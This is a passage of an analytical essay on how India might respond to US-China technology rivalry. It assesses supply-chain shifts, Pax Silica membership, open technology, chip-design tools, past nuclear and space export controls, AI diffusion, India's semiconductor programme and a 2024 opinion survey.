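In *India's moment*, Mohapatra (2025) presented the US-China rivalry as an opportunity for India, though as a partner in a Bengaluru venture capital firm he had an interest in saying so. The Times of India's *From chips to China+1* (2026) notes that tension between the two powers sped up Western efforts to rely less on Chinese supply chains.

The results have fallen short of the slogan. Rhodium Group's *China and the Future of Global Supply Chains* finds that China's share of world production and exports is still growing. Bhowmick (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, put India's annual trade deficit with China at about $99 billion and China's share of India's imports at around 16 per cent. He called the relationship "managed interdependence", because Indian industry needs Chinese goods even where the government distrusts their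 source. A new factory in India may therefore replace imports of finished phones with imports of parts and machines.

Rivalry also gives Beijing a motive to stop factories from leaving. Tracking People's Daily describes new Chinese rules on outbound investment that limit the transfer of supply chains, staff and expertise abroad. Companies that want a factory in India because of the rivalry therefore find it harder to equip one.

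India's best-documented gain is membership of Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on supply chains for chips and AI, which it joined in February 2026. The grouping exists largely because Washington wants supply chains that do not depend on China. Kotasthane warns that membership does not guarantee India a particular number of chips or a particular price. Commitments to Indian data centres total $300 billion, but demand for AI would have drawn much of that without any rivalry. On this evidence, rivalry has probably brought India some investment, though nobody has separated its effect from the effects of India's market, wages and subsidies.

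### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, which partly tests the fear that a thaw would reduce American attention to India. The first meeting, in Beijing, did not settle the contest over technology. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's official summary mentioned it. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

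Many Indian commentators thought the fear had come true. Chenoy (2026), in *Quad and India take second place as US, China cement ties*, argued in June that Washington had downgraded both India and the Quad, the US grouping with India, Japan and Australia. After the September summit, Singh (2026), in *US-China Thaw*, described India as "frozen out", although he reported a consensus that the meeting had more pomp than substance. The Times of India's *As Trump hugs Xi and plugs Sharif, India feels the squeeze* (2026) reported that soon after Xi left, Trump posted a clip of Pakistan's prime minister crediting Trump with preventing a wider war with India in 2025. India denies that Trump played this role.

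Relations between the United States and India have worsened, but it is not clear that the US thaw with China is the reason. Sharma and Kotasthane list the setbacks of 2026. American forces killed three Indian sailors in a strike on a ship off Oman while enforcing a blockade of Iran. Washington imposed a 10 per cent tariff on India over forced labour, and the Senate passed a bill that would allow tariffs of up to 100 per cent over purchases of Russian oil. None of these disputes is about China. Relations also began to worsen in early 2025, months before the Busan truce.

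The essay itself offers a better explanation, that Trump's political movement is hostile to India over trade, migration and Russian oil. Trump's preference for personal deals could explain both the thaw with Xi and the neglect of India, without one causing the other. If so, renewed rivalry with China under Trump would not necessarily restore American interest in India.

Washington continued to engage India after Busan. The interim trade agreement and India's entry into Pax Silica followed within about four months. In November 2026, Trump met Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the other Quad leaders in Manila, the same week he met Xi. Hindustan Times' *Beyond the optics of a quiet Quad* (2026) called the summit brief and largely overlooked, but credited it with progress on maritime surveillance, logistics, cyber security and energy.

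The thaw is also partial. BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved after the talks. Sharma's forecast in June that the rivalry could revive has held up better than the essay's account of a brewing rapprochement. This is awkward for India because American controls are spreading to more third countries while the president seeks better relations with Beijing. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if the two sides fail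 to extend it, Indian carmakers could again have to wait for rare-earth licences.

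## Open technology, collaboration and diffusion as India's response

India cannot control whether relations between the United States and China improve or worsen, so Sharma looks for policies that would help it either way. The unsigned essay in India's World proposes promoting open technology, building technology with foreign partners instead of alone, and spreading AI through the economy. Sharma and Kotasthane have argued for open technology, and Sharma and Prasad for collaboration, while the proposal to spread AI comes from the unsigned essay.

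### Why open technology is harder to withhold

Open technology means software, hardware designs, data or standards that anyone may inspect, use and modify. A government can order a company to stop selling a product, but it has much less power over code that people abroad have already copied. American export rules generally exempt published software. Even the AI diffusion framework, which restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models, did not cover published weights.

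Sharma and Kotasthane want India to lead an Open Technology Maitri ("friendship"), in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society would work out the laws and policies that developing countries need in order to adopt open technology. The goal is techno-strategic autonomy, a country's ability to make its own strategic choices without others coercing it through technology it depends on. Nitin Pai and Kotasthane (2022) had earlier argued in *An Open Tech Strategy for India* that open-source technology could serve autonomy, growth and skills. They released the paper as a draft that anyone could help improve.

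Sharma presented the Maitri to Indian open-source developers at the IndiaFOSS conference. In the abstract of his talk, FOSS United's *Why 'Open Technology Maitri' is a solution for supply chain warfare* (2025), he offers it as an answer to supply chain warfare and tampering, both of which he blames on proprietary technology. Tampering became a pressing concern in September 2024, when Israel blew up pagers in Lebanon and the United States proposed a ban on Chinese technology in connected cars.

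Sharma's case for open technology is stronger as a response to denial of access than to tampering. The pagers had explosives hidden in their batteries, which a published circuit design would not have revealed. Buyers can use an open design to see what a device should contain, but somebody still has to check the device, and Sharma says developing countries lack the capacity to secure their supply chains.

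### Alternatives to CUDA and chip-design tools

The essay in India's World suggests that India work with Europe on an alternative to CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA since 2007, so a company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest its code. Arun (2025), in *Why Intel's Chip Deal May Undercut India's Push for Self-Reliance*, notes that Nvidia has warned Washington against pushing Chinese developers to create their own version of CUDA.

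An open alternative to Nvidia's software would let Indian companies make Nvidia compete with AMD, which already publishes much of its equivalent software. It would do little about export controls, because AMD is also American and a licence rule for advanced chips would cover both companies. India would gain real autonomy only if a company outside American jurisdiction made competitive chips, and India has ruled out Huawei's on security grounds. TSMC would probably manufacture any new Indian or European design, so American rules on foreign-made goods could still apply.

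The essay also recommends open versions of electronic design automation tools, which engineers use to lay out and check a chip's circuits. A few companies dominate this market, and countries that rely on them risk losing access. The US government stopped these companies from selling to China for several weeks in mid-2025, and Trump threatened new controls on critical software that October.

Engineers have made working chips with open tools, but mostly on old processes. A designer needs the factory's process design kit, a set of rules and measurements for its production line. Some factories have published kits for the 130- and 180-nanometre generations, but the makers of advanced chips share theirs only under confidentiality agreements. An Indian designer using free software therefore still depends on TSMC for advanced chips. India could partly address this by having Tata and Powerchip publish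 a kit for the Dholera factory, if Powerchip agreed to disclose the necessary know-how.

### How governments restrict open technology

Governments have also begun looking for ways to control open technology. RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows, lets anyone design a processor without paying for a licence. The organisation behind it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure foreign members. In 2023, American legislators asked their government to restrict Americans from helping China with it.

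Chinese AI models are now a bigger target for US lawmakers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the chairmen recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These recommendations are not law, but if Congress adopted them, Indian IT companies that work on American federal contracts might have to remove Chinese models from their products.

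The chairmen also explain why such controls are hard to enforce. Once users download a model, they can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it very difficult to trace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Sharma values this property, which the chairmen see as a danger.

Open weights protect access only to models that people already have. The committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. An Indian company could keep running its old copy, but it would fall behind as newer models appeared. Open weights are also less transparent than open-source code because nobody can read them line by line, although anyone can modify them. The committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese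 models behave.

### The nuclear and space precedents

The essay in India's World argues that India should form partnerships with other countries in today's technologies while it still can, because earlier partnerships helped it withstand export controls on nuclear and space technology. India had built its foundations in both fields with Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and France before the controls were imposed. Canada supplied a research reactor, for example, and the United States provided the first rocket that India launched, in 1963.

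In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), Arindam Goswami, Sharma's colleague at Takshashila, describes what happened after the partners withdrew. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. India then developed its own uranium enrichment, heavy water, reactors and fuel, which took decades and used money that could have gone to other development. From 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime restricted rocket technology, and India's space agency had to reinvent parts that foreign companies already sold. The agency eventually launched other countries' satellites at low cost.

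This history supports the essay's claim that early partners helped, but advocates of home-grown technology can cite it too, because it includes long periods of expensive self-reliance. In the nuclear case, one of the partnerships that prepared India for the embargo also helped to provoke it, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in the Canadian reactor.

Chips are a harder problem than reactors or rockets. An Indian reactor with an old design still produces electricity, and a government can buy a few rockets at almost any price, but a chip factory has to make millions of nearly flawless circuits at a price its competitors set. By the time it masters one generation, the leaders have moved on. Goswami recognises part of this. He finds that denial works when several countries together control the supply chain and the target has no other partners and cannot easily adapt. He also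 notes that ASML's position and the difficulty of advanced manufacturing could keep the leaders ahead for a long time.

Sharma still concludes that controls on chips and AI are highly unlikely to have a large lasting effect, because fast-changing technologies are harder to deny and capable countries adapt. This is convincing for software, where ideas spread through published papers. In manufacturing, fast change also means that a country trying to catch up has to match technology that keeps advancing. The adaptation he describes depends on China's research base and enormous home market. China has spent far more than India plans to, yet by the estimate McGuire gave Congress, it still cannot make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale.

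India's experience with supercomputers is a closer comparison. The United States restricted supercomputer exports to India after India's 1998 nuclear tests. Goswami reports that India's National Supercomputing Mission, begun in 2015, has installed 37 machines, with roughly half their content made in India and a combined speed of about 40 petaflops (40,000 trillion operations a second). By Nvidia's specifications, about 600 H100s could match that speed at the 64-bit precision scientists use. The IndiaAI Mission had secured some 38,000 foreign-designed GPUs by February 2026. India has gained far more compute by buying from abroad than by building at home, which favours Sharma's position as long as foreign suppliers are willing to sell.

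### Ding's argument for diffusion

The third proposal draws on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. He argues that the countries that spread these technologies best gained most from past industrial revolutions, whether or not they invented them. India’s World cites his examples of Britain, which spread mechanical skills across its industries between 1780 and 1840, and the United States, which spread manufacturing with interchangeable parts between 1870 and 1914.

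In Ding's third case, Japan led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the American economy, because computing spread more widely in the United States. If the same holds for AI, India could gain more by training people to use it in hospitals, on farms and in small firms than by making the chips it runs on.

Rhodium Group found that subsidised compute in India was severely underused, so India currently lacks users more than chips. Government spending nevertheless favours chips. The Cabinet approved about Rs 104 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 and Rs 1.275 trillion, about twelve times as much, for the second phase of its chip programme in 2026. The comparison is rough because private companies pay for much of AI's spread.

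Ding was explaining how countries grow powerful over decades, not how they resist coercion. An economy that uses AI everywhere has more to lose if a supplier cuts it off, as the American order on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. Diffusion would therefore increase India's dependence unless companies could fall back on models they already hold, so the diffusion proposal relies on the one for open technology. Sharma connects the two for a different reason, which is that open technologies spread more easily than proprietary ones.

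### India's chip programme in late 2026

The Indian government has meanwhile approved twelve chip plants with a total investment of more than Rs 1.64 trillion, or about $17 billion, according to the Cabinet's announcement on PMIndia.

| Type of plant | Approved | In production, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon chip factory (Dholera) | 1 | 0 |
| Silicon carbide factory, for power electronics | 1 | 0 |
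| Micro-LED display factory | 1 | 0 |
| Packaging and testing | 9 | 5 |

Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi were the first to start production. Kumar (2026), in *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*, reported the opening of two more plants on 17 September. All five plants package and test chips made elsewhere.

The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expects the first wafer from the Rs 910 billion Dholera factory in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). The most advanced chips planned for Dholera are 28-nanometre, a generation TSMC began mass-producing in 2011. The project is a collaboration in which Powerchip provides the process technology, and Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reports that Tata has announced further partnerships to speed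 up the work.

On 15 July 2026 the Cabinet approved the second phase, Semicon 2.0, worth $13.2 billion. It will fund chip design, machines and materials, packaging, research and training as well as factories. Yadav (2026), in *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0*, reports that the government wants four or five more factories and that skills and research remain serious gaps. The urgency comes from imports, which totalled almost $150 billion over the nine financial years to 2025 and grew by 23 per cent a year, according to a government factsheet summarised in IANS's *India goes for big push towards self-reliance in semiconductors* (2026).

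None of this will give India its own AI chips soon. Krishnan (2026), in *Can India become the next semiconductor hub after Taiwan?*, puts the cost of one leading-edge factory at more than $20 billion, more than the whole budget of Semicon 2.0. V. Kamakoti, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, told him that 28-nanometre chips would meet most of India's needs and that India should master them before attempting 3 nanometres. That is sensible advice for cars and appliances, but India would still have to buy its GPUs abroad.

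### Self-reliance, Pax Silica and the limits of foreign policy

T.K. Arun, a columnist and former editor at the Economic Times, worries that Intel's plan to make chips with Tata could weaken the effort to develop Indian technology. If Washington forbade sales of chips containing American technology to Indian defence companies, he argues, Tata would have to obey because it does so much business in the United States. He would welcome Intel's offer if the proceeds paid for Indian research.

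Arun builds his case partly on weak evidence. He treats the three-tier framework as still in force in December 2025, seven months after BIS had said it would not enforce it. He also writes that Chinese companies have built most of the equipment for advanced chips, whereas McGuire estimates that a factory with only Chinese tools could reach only about 90 nanometres. His point about defence still holds, because the armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that answers to another government. Many military systems use older chips, which India could realistically learn to make. But even Dholera would not meet his standard, because it depends on Taiwanese know-how and foreign machines.

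India's government has chosen to move closer to Washington, signing the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026 during an AI summit in New Delhi. Outlook India's *Will India Join The AI High Table With Pax Silica?* says the immediate gain is closer ties between Indian engineers and foreign companies, but warns that Washington could use India's place in an American supply chain as leverage in a later dispute.

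In *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, Desai fears a "subcontractor trap", in which India supplies data, talent and customers while Western companies keep the designs, factories and intellectual property. She also expects American export law to apply to Indian firms even when they have complied with India's own controls, which could obstruct trade with Russia or Iran. She credits Pax Silica with freeing India from the tier 2 limits, but Washington had abandoned those limits nine months before India joined. Her worry about subcontracting looks better founded, because all five of India's working plants do packaging and testing.

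Packaging can also be a first step toward making chips. Sandeep Bhardwaj, an independent historian, writes in *Geopolitical Limits of India's Semiconductor Ambitions* (The India Forum, 2024) that South Korea and Taiwan began as cheap offshore sites for American companies and were making chips by the 1980s. Washington gave both countries money and technical help because they were allies on the front line of the Cold War. India is unlikely to become a treaty ally, and its ties with Russia would make American strategists uneasy about handing over advanced technology.

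Bhardwaj sees other limits. Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines are competing for the same plants. China had invested close to $100 billion in chips since 2014, and its border dispute with India rules out the Chinese investment that Malaysia can attract. India has also held back from East Asian trade, notably by refusing to join a 15-country regional agreement in 2019. These limits would hardly affect packaging but would matter more as India attempted more advanced work.

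The history Sharma recounts is also a reason to avoid full alignment. When Japan, an ally, caught up with American chipmakers in the 1980s, the Reagan administration threatened a trade war and obtained limits on Japanese exports. Sharma's proposal would be better if it included Bhardwaj's recommendation of closer economic ties with East Asia. Europe may be a good partner for open software, but most of the companies that could teach India to make chips are in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

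### The Technopolitik survey

Avinash Shet and Sharma tried to find out which of these paths Indians prefer. Their ten-question survey was open to anyone willing to answer in November and December 2024, and 502 people responded. Of these, 40.2 per cent came from the private sector and 21.5 per cent from the defence and security forces. The first question in the Takshashila Institution's report was about India's highest priority for technology over the next decade.

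| Option | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate with the US, UK and France for rapid technological development | 220 | 43.8% |
| Develop indigenous technology even if it is not the best in class | 181 | 36.1% |
| Leave procurement policy to the private sector | 85 | 16.9% |
| Buy the latest technology from other countries | 16 | 3.2% |

Shet and Sharma say a majority favoured collaboration, but 43.8 per cent is less than half, though it was the largest share. Their wording probably also raised support for collaboration, because they paired it with a benefit and indigenous technology with a drawback. Respondents also had to choose one option, whereas India's nuclear and space programmes had used both.

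Answers on chips leaned slightly the other way. Building a few factories was the first priority for government for 49.8 per cent of respondents, while 44.8 per cent chose starting many design companies and 5.4 per cent chose relying on global supply chains or imports. On partners for critical technologies, 45.4 per cent chose the United States and 20.5 per cent chose Israel. The report describes Israel as a close second, which is hard to understand given that gap. Israel came first among defence and security respondents.

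Sharma and Shet discuss the survey results in *It's the economy, stupid*, published in India's World, and argue that economic considerations shape how Indians think about technology and power. The survey used no sampling, so its figures describe only the people who chose to answer, not Indian opinion in general. None of its ten questions was about open technology, and the last answers came in before the diffusion framework, the rare-earth shortages and the order on Anthropic's models gave Indians new reasons to doubt their foreign suppliers.
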